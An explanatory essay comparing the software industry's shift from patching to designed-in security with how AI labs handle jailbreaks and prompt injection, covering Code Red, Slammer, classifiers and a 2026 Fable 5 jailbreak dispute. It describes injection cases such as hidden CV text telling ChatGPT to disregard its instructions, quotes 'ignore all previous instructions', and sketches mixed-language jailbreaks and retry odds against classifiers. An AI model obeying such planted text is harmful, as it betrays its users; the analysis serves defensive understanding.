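# What AI labs can learn from the software industry's move from patching to designed-in security

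## Software flaws, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Software security means keeping programs from doing things their makers and users never allowed, such as giving a stranger private files or turning on a microphone for them. For years, vendors mostly fixed security flaws after someone found them. In the early 2000s large vendors, Microsoft first among them, began to build security into how they designed, wrote and released products. The companies that develop large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now face attacks too. Some users word requests so that a model produces what its developer tried to block. Strangers plant text that diverts a model from its user's task. AI labs often respond to such attacks one at a time, and some researchers think they are repeating the software vendors' early mistake.

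### A flaw and its patch

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system break its own security rules. Apple's video-calling app, FaceTime, had one in January 2019. SecurityWeek reported that callers could ring someone, add their own number to the group chat, and hear the other person before that person answered. The vulnerability was a mistake in the program's logic. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a flaw, which in this case was callers adding their own number.

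Grant Thompson, a 14-year-old from Arizona, found the FaceTime flaw that allowed eavesdropping nine days before Apple commented on it, according to Fortune's *Apple apologizes for major FaceTime glitch that allowed eavesdropping* (2019). Apple first turned off group calls for everyone, then released a patch on February 7. A patch is a change that a vendor issues after release to remove or block one known flaw. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 12.1.4* (2019) describes this one as "improved state management", which roughly means that the program kept better track of what stage a call had reached.

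Both steps protected people, but the first removed the feature. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) observe in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, that only a patch, an update or a flaw-free newer version can eliminate a vulnerability completely without removing functionality. They also warn that risk usually rises once a flaw is public, because attackers are then more likely to write exploits for it, while the patch may still be days or months away.

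A patch for an ordinary program can fully fix the flaw it addresses, but it doesn't fix other flaws. When Apple audited the rest of FaceTime, it found another problem in the Live Photos feature and had to fix that too. Designed-in security means preventing flaws, or limiting their harm, through decisions made before release. If Apple had built FaceTime so that no sound could leave a phone until its owner pressed the answer button, whatever the rest of the program did, the same mistake in the group-call logic would probably have been harmless.

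### What a chat model receives

FaceTime runs code that engineers wrote line by line. A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far.

The developer of an application has usually written instructions for the model, often called a system prompt, which come before the user's message. They might tell the model to act as a math tutor or to answer questions about an airline's flights. If the model can search the web or open files, it also receives the contents of those pages and documents. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as one continuous stream of tokens that contains the instructions, the user's requests, the retrieved pages and the model's own earlier reasoning.

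Markers in the stream label its parts. For example, one marker opens the user's turn and another introduces material from a tool such as a web browser. Labs also rank the sources by trust. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks system messages highest, followed by the developer, the user and tools, and a model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only when it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. But Ye and colleagues measured how models internally represent the source of a text and found that style outweighed the label, so a command on a web page can register as the user's own request because it sounds like one.

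*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) concludes that a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its input tokens, carry no built-in tag to separate trusted text from untrusted text. The developer's instructions and the untrusted text are joined into one sequence, a single function converts every token into an embedding in the same way, and the model computes its next action from the whole sequence. Databases can enforce a separation, which is how web developers stop SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in the text entered into an ordinary form field. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned fellow security professionals in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against assuming that language models can do the same. He argued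 that inside a model there are no "instructions" or "data", only a next token to predict.

Labs therefore add safeguards, a term that covers any measure meant to stop a model's misuse. Safety training is the oldest. A model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. The lab then trains it further, or fine-tunes it, on examples that include requests it should decline and suitable responses to them. Training can also teach a model which sources rank above others. OpenAI generated conversations in which a lower-ranked message tried to override a higher-ranked one, and rewarded the model for following the higher-ranked one. On one internal test of conflicts between developer and user, a small model's score rose from 0.83 to 0.95. This large gain makes a correct response more likely, but the model still reads all the messages in a single stream with no barrier between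 them.

A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. It can miss something dangerous or block a harmless request (a false positive). Labs can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes setting the model's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. In addition to training and classifiers, Anthropic limits who can access some capabilities and reviews usage afterwards for signs of abuse.

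### Who attacks and who is harmed

A jailbreak is an attack in which the user prompts a model to produce what its developer tried to block. In a harmless example from OpenAI, the developer tells a model to tutor a student in math without giving away answers. The student asks for the solution of x² + 2x + 1 = 0, adding "pretty please". If the model replies that x = −1, the student has jailbroken it. A serious jailbreak may give the user help with a cyberattack or a weapon, which would harm people outside the conversation. Most jailbreaks unlock one particular behavior, but Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of blocked requests.

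In prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by placing text in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email, which the model then treats as instructions. Louis Taylor, a recruiter in Britain, found an attempt in an engineer's CV, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). The applicant had added a line at the bottom, in white text on a white page, telling ChatGPT to disregard its instructions and report that the candidate was exceptionally well qualified. Taylor saw it only because he had turned all the text black for his review. If a chatbot had screened the CV and followed the line, Taylor would have received a worthless recommendation without knowing it, even though he had asked for nothing improper.

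Attacks on a model can do more harm when it can act as well as write. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a case in which a user asks an AI agent to deal with the night's emails. One email contains text planted by an attacker, and the agent sends the attacker the user's bank statements.

People constantly confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) opened a March post by complaining that, in his experience, people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Some researchers deliberately draw the boundary elsewhere. Ye and colleagues count a chat jailbreak as prompt injection if the user's message imitates a more trusted source, because they care about the mechanism, which is the same in that case.

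For a comparison with software security, though, who attacks whom matters more than how the attack works. Prompt injection looks much like a conventional break-in, in which an outsider turns a victim's own system against them, and both user and developer want to stop it. That leaves room for defenses that work even when the model has been fooled. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* borrows one from traditional security engineering. An attacker needs both a way to influence the system and a capability worth hijacking, such as sending information to a third party, so engineers can guard against the combination. For example, removing an agent's ability to send email prevents a malicious web page from using it to email out the user's bank statements.

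That remedy does little against someone who jailbreaks a model to get dangerous information, because the harm is done once the model answers. The developer has to decide which answers to withhold, and the wording of a request may not be enough to go on. A company's security team and a criminal can both ask a model to find the weak points in a piece of code, so Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four bands of risk instead of blocking the subject outright. The FaceTime case did not raise this problem, because nobody had a legitimate reason to listen in on an unanswered call. A practice from the software industry may therefore work well against prompt injection and badly against jailbreaks, or the reverse, and judging "AI security" as a whole would hide that difference.

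### The argument that labs are only patching

In January 2025, Williams-King, Le and colleagues argued in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that safety fine-tuning has become a cat-and-mouse game familiar to security engineers. Someone publishes a jailbreak, the lab blocks that technique, and many similar ones remain. The authors, who include the AI researchers Adam Oberman and Yoshua Bengio, want labs to design models for security from the beginning.

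They argue that defenders can't stay ahead in an arms race when a new attack takes far fewer resources than a new defense. Software has long had this problem. They cite an estimate of 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines in an average professional codebase, and an attacker may need only one. The imbalance looked worse to them with language models. Bloggers with no special resources maintained lists of working jailbreaks, and researchers had used one model to generate attacks on another, while each defense took technical work and more training. They also cite Xu and colleagues, who compared nine attack methods and four defenses in 2024 and judged the defenses "generally ineffective". To escape this arms race, they argue, defenders should invest heavily up front in techniques that make attacks require substantial resources.

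Their most striking example is the phrase "ignore all previous instructions", which they say would break any system prompt on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. They cite a Know Your Meme entry and a news story about OpenAI's countermeasure, which are good evidence that the trick was famous and long-lived but weak evidence that it always worked. Their precedent from image recognition is stronger. Researchers in that field wrote about 9,000 papers on tiny alterations that make a classifier mislabel a picture, and never found a satisfactory lasting defense. The attackers generally had access to the model's internal workings, which ChatGPT users do not. Even so, they cite the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who thinks language models may be harder to defend.

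The other part of the case is that gaps tend to remain when engineers add security to a system that wasn't designed for it. Williams-King and colleagues give the internet's routing system as an example. Separately owned networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, but the original protocol doesn't check whether these announcements are true, so an operator can attract traffic meant for someone else, by accident or on purpose. A redesign would now be extremely expensive, so the remaining option is to build a secure layer on top. The researchers argue that safety fine-tuning is also a retrofit of this kind. It comes after a model has learned from a vast range of text, and the model can respond to far more kinds of input than the safety examples could cover.

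They show this with a question about breaking into a car. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused it in English and in Japanese, but answered a version that combined the two languages. The authors suggest that the safety examples had covered each language separately but never the combination. Another of their demonstrations is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs useful help as well as a way past the safeguard. A smaller model accepted an encoded request that it had refused in plain words, but its reply decoded to near-nonsense.

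The test cases in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* all involve models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o, o1-preview and Microsoft's first Bing chatbot. The biggest change in defenses since then bears directly on the arms-race argument. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first set of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but required 23.7% more computation and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that requires about 1% more computation than running the model without classifiers and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. People hired to attack it made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Attacking that system now takes substantial effort, but it is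 still a retrofit, similar to the secure layer that Williams-King and colleagues describe for the internet.

Newer evidence on prompt injection is less favorable to defenders. Ye and colleagues (2026) cite tests in which human attackers succeeded nearly every time against models with almost perfect scores on standard injection benchmarks. They infer that the models had learned to recognize familiar attacks but could not reliably tell whose text they were processing. This is similar to the 2025 criticism of patching, but it concerns newer models.

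AI labs do not expect to eliminate jailbreaks. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model completely resistant to them. It adds in a footnote that software is never free of vulnerabilities either, though those are generally easier for engineers to find and patch.

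## Why software vendors stopped relying on patches

A patch protects only the computers it is installed on. Around 2000, most software ran on customers' own machines, so even if a vendor finished a fix within weeks, hundreds of thousands of those machines could remain open to attack. Microsoft learned this from damaging attacks between 2001 and 2003.

### The patch cycle and its weak points

Dacey (2003) described the usual patching process to the US Congress on behalf of its audit office, the GAO, in *Effective Patch Management is Critical to Mitigating Software Vulnerabilities*. Someone finds a flaw and reports it to the vendor. The vendor's engineers confirm the flaw, then write and test a patch or a workaround, such as turning off the vulnerable program. On a set date, the vendor publishes a bulletin that describes the flaw, its severity and the systems it affects, with a link to the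 patch. Customers then have to install the patch.

Dacey also gives the dates for one Windows flaw, which let an attacker take complete control of a remote computer. A research group reported it to Microsoft on June 28, 2003. Microsoft confirmed it within hours and released a patch on July 16. On July 25 a group called Xfocus published code that could exploit the flaw. On August 11 someone released Blaster, a worm, or program that copies itself across a network without anyone's help. It reportedly infected more than 120,000 unpatched computers in 36 hours, and Maryland's Motor Vehicle Administration had to shut down. By these dates customers had 26 days to install the patch before Blaster appeared, although Dacey says elsewhere in his testimony that the worm appeared almost simultaneously with the announcement of the flaw.

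Customers had reasons to delay patching, since it took staff time and could mean taking a system offline. Attackers could read the bulletin as well, and they might learn more from the patch, because comparing a program before and after a fix can reveal the flaw. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, the security researcher Eric Rescorla reported persistent rumors that attackers did this. He also cited earlier research which found that break-ins stay fairly rare while only a description of a flaw is public, then rise sharply once someone releases a tool to exploit it.

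Even a patch that everyone installs leaves similar mistakes in place. Microsoft's *Index Server Search Function Contains Unchecked Buffer* (2001), a bulletin from May 10, came with a patch for a flaw in the company's search software for web servers. A buffer is memory set aside for input. If a program doesn't check the length of the input, the excess can overwrite neighboring memory and may let an attacker run their own code. Less than six weeks later, Microsoft published *Unchecked Buffer in Index Server ISAPI Extension Could Enable Web Server Compromise* (2001), about the same kind of mistake in the same product. Cherry (2001), an analyst who followed the company, counted it as the second unchecked buffer in three months in an add-on to Microsoft's web server, after one in the printing add-on. Either flaw could give a remote attacker complete control.

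Security specialists had complained about this way of working for decades. In the early 1970s, studies for the US Air Force examined computers shared by many people. Attack teams kept getting in, and the studies concluded that repairing each hole would not make such a system secure, because security had to come from the design. Critics came to call the habit "penetrate and patch". In the late 1990s Gary McGraw, a software security researcher, urged developers to abandon it and test for security while building a product. He argued that vendors can patch only the flaws they know about, that a rushed patch may introduce new ones, and that overworked administrators often never install it. By January 2002 an analyst at the research firm IDC was making a similar complaint about Microsoft. According to *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002), he said the company had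 patched whichever program was in trouble without reconsidering the architecture that let attackers in.

### Code Red and Nimda

Microsoft announced the second Index Server flaw on June 18, 2001, in an emailed bulletin that urged administrators to patch immediately. Ryan Finley, the president of SurveyMonkey, forwarded it with the advice "Better fix it quick", and the mailing-list post *IIS Security Tip* (2001) preserves his message.

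Many people did not install the patch, and the Code Red worm began exploiting the flaw on July 12. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown tracked its spread by recording the traffic that infected machines sent to blocks of internet addresses the researchers monitored. The worm spread slowly at first because its author had made a mistake that caused every copy to try the same list of addresses. On July 19 a corrected version infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, at a peak of over 2,000 a minute. It stopped spreading at midnight only because its author had programmed it to switch to flooding the White House website with traffic. Testimony on the U.S. Senate website lists some reported effects: the White House changed its web address, the Defense Department briefly shut down its public sites, and FedEx delivered packages late.

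The cost estimates are much less reliable than the infection counts. GAO (2001) put the losses at more than $2.4 billion. The research firm Computer Economics estimated $2.6 billion, which StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2001) breaks down into $1.1 billion for inspecting and cleaning servers and $1.5 billion for lost productivity. That estimate assumed about a million infected servers. Moore and colleagues showed that such a number can easily be too high. Over two weeks in August, they saw two million addresses spreading the worm, but no more than about 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. Many internet providers regularly gave customers new addresses, so one infected computer could be counted several times.

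Code Red was due to start spreading again at the end of July, and officials and companies held a joint event to warn the public. Microsoft's *Government and Industry Groups Warn "Code Red" Internet Worm Ready for Serious Strike* (2001) explains that there was no "master switch" to turn the worm off, so the only real solution was for users to fix their own machines. Every day, Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 computers chosen at random from those originally infected. In the last week of July, despite national news coverage, the share with the patch rose by an average of only 1.5% a day. The share rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm had started spreading again. In mid-August, about 60% of the infected machines in the United States had the patch, compared with 13% in China.

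Some owners probably did not know that the warnings applied to them. The number of active infections rose at about eight in the morning and fell in the evening, even though companies normally leave web servers on overnight. Moore and colleagues suspected that many of the infected machines were office desktops running a web server without the user's knowledge. Better bulletins would have done little to help these users. They would not have needed the patch if the software had left the web server off until someone asked for it. Microsoft had trouble with its own machines too, and its networks had the most simultaneous infections.

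Nimda followed in September 2001 and reportedly infected hundreds of thousands of computers, although a patch had been available since the previous month. In a retrospective Microsoft published in 2022, the engineer Michael Howard recalls that the two worms led some customers to reconsider using the company's web server.

### The Gates memo and the halt in development

Responding to flaws also took engineers away from new products. Late in 2001, researchers found a major vulnerability in Windows XP, only months after its release. So many customers called for help that Microsoft had to bus in engineers, many from the team working on the next version of Windows, to answer the phones, according to Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade*.

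Howard recalls that the company's team behind .NET, a platform for building and running applications, had already paused development in October 2001 to train its engineers and search for flaws. In December he spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates, then the company's chairman, and gave him a book on secure code that Howard had co-written.

On January 15, 2002, Gates emailed all full-time employees a memo, which The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reproduces in full. He praised the teams that had worked around the clock on fixes, but wanted new approaches to design that would "dramatically reduce" the number of problems needing a fix. When a team had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, he wrote, "we need to choose security". The Register was unimpressed by his example of good practice, a change to the Outlook email program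 that stopped some viruses, because Microsoft had made it only after years of public humiliation. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, noted that this was the company's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top.

As a result of the memo, Richard Purcell, the head of Microsoft's privacy office, announced on February 1 that the company would stop writing new code for a month and review its old code. USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a lecture slide that cites the New York Times, puts the number of programmers at 7,000. Windows Central's *From a Bill Gates memo to an industry practice* says the halt covered the whole Windows division, whose developers trained in reviewing code, anticipating attacks and trying to break into their own software. The first product to benefit was Windows Server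 2003. Steve Lipner, a director in Microsoft's security group, recalls in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that the company turned this effort into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle, in July 2004.

Before Windows Server 2003 came out, another worm showed that a patch doesn't protect customers who don't install it. Slammer began spreading on January 25, 2003, through a flaw in SQL Server, a database program that Microsoft had patched the previous July. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) counted at least 75,000 infected machines and estimated that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable ones within ten minutes. It carried no code to destroy or steal anything, but its traffic overwhelmed networks. Some Bank of America cash machines failed, airlines canceled flights, and computers on a nuclear power plant's network could not communicate.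 According to media reports cited by Dacey, the worm also infected some of Microsoft's own systems.

Richard Pethia directed the CERT Coordination Center, which tracks internet attacks and helps organizations respond. *Testimony of Richard D. Pethia* compared the time between each worm's discovery and widespread damage, which was days for Code Red, about an hour for Nimda, and only minutes for Slammer. Many sites began filtering out Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then it had already infected almost every machine it could. The vulnerable software dated from before the memo, so Slammer is little evidence of whether the reforms were working. It does show that a vendor could no longer count on customers to patch after an attack had begun.

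### Whether fixing flaws uses them up

Patching might still have made software safer in the long run. If a program contains a fixed number of flaws, and patches never add new ones, each fix leaves fewer for attackers to find. Rescorla looked for signs that the supply of flaws was shrinking. He used the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, and selected 1,678 flaws from the products with the most entries. He followed four releases separately: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. If the supply was shrinking, people should have found fewer flaws in each release as it aged, but he saw no reliable decline in any. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline in the rate of discovery. Pooling all the data, which exaggerates any decline, suggested that half the flaws would be found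 in about two and a half years, but it remained possible that the supply wasn't shrinking at all.

This bears on whether to publish flaws in the first place. Suppose that announcing a flaw leads to break-ins costing C_pub, because attackers reach some machines before the patch does. If the finder keeps quiet, there is a probability p that an attacker discovers the same flaw. The attacker then exploits it secretly, at a cost of C_priv, until someone notices and the public wave of break-ins happens anyway. Announcing the flaw reduces the expected damage only if

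p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret exploitation does a quarter as much damage as the wave of attacks after disclosure, finding and publishing a flaw reduces harm only if the chance that attackers would have found it themselves is above 80%. But if a program has a huge number of flaws and people find them in random order, the chance of two people finding the same one is tiny. Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not show enough improvement in security to justify the effort spent on finding and publishing flaws.

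The assumption of random order is the weakest part of this argument. In a June 2004 mailing list discussion, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that in his experience people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied that the question was open and needed more study. Another participant pointed out that a worm could exploit an unannounced flaw, in which case C_priv might be enormous. Rescorla had limited confidence in his results because the data was "in quite bad shape". ICAT did not record when a flaw had entered a program, so he had to infer it from the versions listed as vulnerable, and those lists were often incomplete.

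Ozment and Schechter's 2006 paper *Milk or Wine* avoided that problem by studying only OpenBSD, a free operating system whose entire history is public. Its developers have long made security a priority, so if its supply of flaws wasn't shrinking, the supply in less careful projects presumably wasn't either. Ozment and Schechter collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 and searched old versions of the code by hand to find out when each had first appeared. Of these, 87 were already present at the start of that period.

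Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. So the supply was shrinking, but slowly. The median old flaw survived at least 2.6 years after the study began. Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found about 68% of the old flaws after seven and a half years, which would leave almost a third still in the code. This estimate is tentative, because only one of the seven statistical models fit the data acceptably.

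Reports may also have dropped because people were looking less hard, since nobody had recorded how much time they spent searching. On the other hand, OpenBSD's developers had added protections that made some of the remaining flaws less harmful. A count of flaws leaves out that improvement, and Ozment and Schechter had no unbiased way to measure severity. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became more secure with time, but newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

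The OpenBSD results are better evidence than Rescorla's, but they are only modestly encouraging for a vendor like Microsoft. At least 61% of the lines in the last version of OpenBSD studied were the same as in the first, while Windows grew from about 15 million lines of code in Windows 95 to a reported 35 million in Windows 2000. Years of patching could make old code safer while new code added more flaws, so Microsoft also had to reduce the number of flaws its engineers introduced.

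### What patching kept doing

Vendors kept patching after they adopted designed-in security. Gates had asked in his memo for customers to get fixes automatically, and in 2003 Microsoft began releasing its security updates on a regular monthly date, Patch Tuesday, so that customers could plan for them. CERT estimated at the time that keeping systems up to date would prevent about 95% of network intrusions. Rescorla also recommended automatic patching, despite his doubts about finding flaws. Faster installation reduces the damage that follows a flaw's announcement, which makes reporting the flaw more worthwhile. He warned, though, that a fast worm released soon after an announcement could still do great harm.

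Outsiders also kept reporting flaws. In 2022, Microsoft said its security response team had assessed more than 70,000 potential vulnerabilities reported by outsiders over 20 years and issued more than 7,600 CVEs, the public identifiers for confirmed flaws. James Forshaw, an outside researcher who had spent those years looking for flaws in Windows, thought that exploitable ones had definitely become harder to find, but that there were also more places to look.

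Microsoft's move into cloud computing removed some of the delay that had helped the worms spread. The company operates the computers that run its Azure service, so it can fix flaws in the service's software without waiting for customers to install anything.

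## How AI labs patch a jailbreak

AI labs run their best-known models on computers they control, as Microsoft does with Azure, so a change to a model or its classifiers reaches every user at once. Labs therefore avoid the slowest part of the software patch cycle. They have difficulty with the earlier steps of deciding what counts as a flaw and reliably removing it.

### From report to release

A lab first has to learn of a jailbreak, through reports from testers it hires, government institutes, other companies and the public. Anthropic takes reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in its model Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report security flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about the company's preparations for releasing the model GPT-6 Astra, mentions a 24-hour rapid-response program.

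The lab then tries to reproduce the jailbreak. An engineer in 2001 could confirm an unchecked buffer by sending one overlong input, but a model may answer the same request differently each time, so the lab has to repeat the attempt and measure how often it works. Staff also need to see what users typed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, a policy it admits has real drawbacks with customers.

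Next the lab judges how serious the jailbreak is. Anthropic asks, among other things, whether weaker models would have given the same help, and it has since drafted a severity scale with other companies. Apple had no reason to make that comparison, because the FaceTime flaw would have been just as bad if a rival's app had shared it.

A lab can patch a jailbreak by training the main model to refuse, or it can leave that model unchanged and retrain a smaller classifier. Anthropic's classifiers learn from artificial conversations based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to block. For the cybersecurity classifiers on a later model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how staff gathered harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried them most. They then kept adding attacks generated by the company's automated red-teamers. Engineers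 can't find and rewrite the line that let a jailbreak through a classifier, as they could with the faulty logic in FaceTime, so the lab retrains it on more examples.

Retraining can undo earlier fixes, and it can make the classifier block harmless requests. OpenAI checks for the first problem by rerunning jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing, which software engineers call regression testing. For the second problem, *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes adjusting classifiers until they refused 0.1% of a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Anthropic then ran its final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month starting in December 2025 to see what it would block.

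Releasing the fix is the easy part when the lab hosts the model. Attackers can't compare the old and new classifiers directly, as they can with the files changed by a Windows patch, although they can still send requests and see what gets blocked. The exception is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that a developer cannot patch jailbreaks in copies it no longer hosts. This is worse than Microsoft's position in 2001, because most owners of vulnerable web servers would have wanted the patch if they had known about it, whereas someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no reason to install a fix.

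### The safety margin

A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the lab chooses the score at which blocking starts. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Many of the requests in it are for ordinary security work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find.

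The margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier may obtain only responses that the lab blocked out of caution. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, in contrast to a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks a specific dangerous behavior.

To block less of users' harmless work without moving the boundary, a lab needs a more accurate classifier, which takes more compute to run. Anthropic limits the extra compute by using two classifiers. The first takes little compute and screens every exchange. It sends anything suspicious to the second, more accurate one, which makes the final decision. In the December trial, the first classifier sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second. Since the whole system refused only 0.05% of traffic, the second must have cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received.

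No choice of boundary removes every mistake. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, explains that a model approximates the boundary from its training data, and that better data can improve the approximation but never make it perfect. The Index Server patch was different, because a program that correctly checks the length of its input rejects every overlong input.

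### Fable 5 in June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms: Fable 5, for the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch, and testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards.

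Within days, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. The US government learned of the findings, and on Friday, June 12, officials and Anthropic's executives argued about them in a series of calls. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison, who was running a script to detect the cutoff, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Apple had also begun by turning off group FaceTime for all its users, but Apple made that decision itself.

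The government said it had offered Anthropic an easier option. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had first tried to get the company to pause the release. The next day, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarizes his account. Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon had to be considered serious. Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", a remark repeated by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Semafor also reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that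 the White House had not raised this when discussing the jailbreak.

Anthropic disputed that there was much to fix. According to Fortune (2026), it argued in the calls that other available models could easily do the same thing, but it did not persuade officials. In a public statement that evening, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. It added that every lab's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a standard of recalling models over them would halt almost all new releases.

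When Anthropic later tested the comparison, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. This is good evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have, although it comes from the company with the most to lose. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned only the vulnerabilities. The company acknowledged the exploit code on June 30, while people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that such code was the main issue (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*).

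Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she concluded that the researchers had made the kind of requests defenders make every day. She wrote that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defense. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized a letter against the controls that nearly 150 security leaders signed, though Moussouris said her colleagues had not read the paper. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026) was less sympathetic to Anthropic, observing in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that people had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within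 days. His short post doesn't discuss how much the bypass let them do.

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user is notified and the request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing center examined the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

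The model had been unavailable for 19 days. Microsoft took about as long to patch the flaw that Blaster later exploited, but many customers had not installed the patch when the worm arrived. Every Fable 5 user had the new classifier from the first day. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that she had predicted exactly this. She added that most of the organizations needing help would never qualify for access to Mythos.

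Anthropic has since moved part of the way toward her position. Fable 5.1, which it released in September, lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Its policy also permits inputs that demonstrate a vulnerability, but still prohibits working exploits. Much of what the Amazon researchers obtained in June would apparently be allowed now. Apple, by contrast, could not have decided three months later that listening in on unanswered calls was acceptable. When a lab patches a jailbreak that involves dual-use requests, it is enforcing a policy about who should get what help, and it may later regret that policy.

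### What "99% blocked" means for a persistent attacker

A block rate of 99% sounds close to a complete fix, but an attacker can try more than once. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that one attempt's result has no bearing on the next. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. That chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after about 300. Cutting p to 0.1% lowers the chance of success in 100 attempts to 9.5%, but it returns to 63% after 1,000 attempts, which are tedious to type by hand but easy to script.

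For Fable 5, 63% is too high. Anthropic's figure was "over" 99%, and the company says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, so a useful answer is less likely than an unblocked one.

Assuming that attempts are independent can also mislead. If a jailbreak always works for one task in a hundred and never works for the others, its average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who needs help with one particular task still has only a 1% chance after a hundred attempts. More generally, when p varies between tasks, putting the average p into the formula overstates the average chance of success, because retrying adds little on tasks where the jailbreak almost never works. (The formula's (1 − p)^k term is a convex function of p.) OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts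 were independent, eight would give an attacker slightly better than even odds of getting past Astra's refusals, but the 8.5% of requests that succeed may be largely the same ones every time, which would make retrying less useful.

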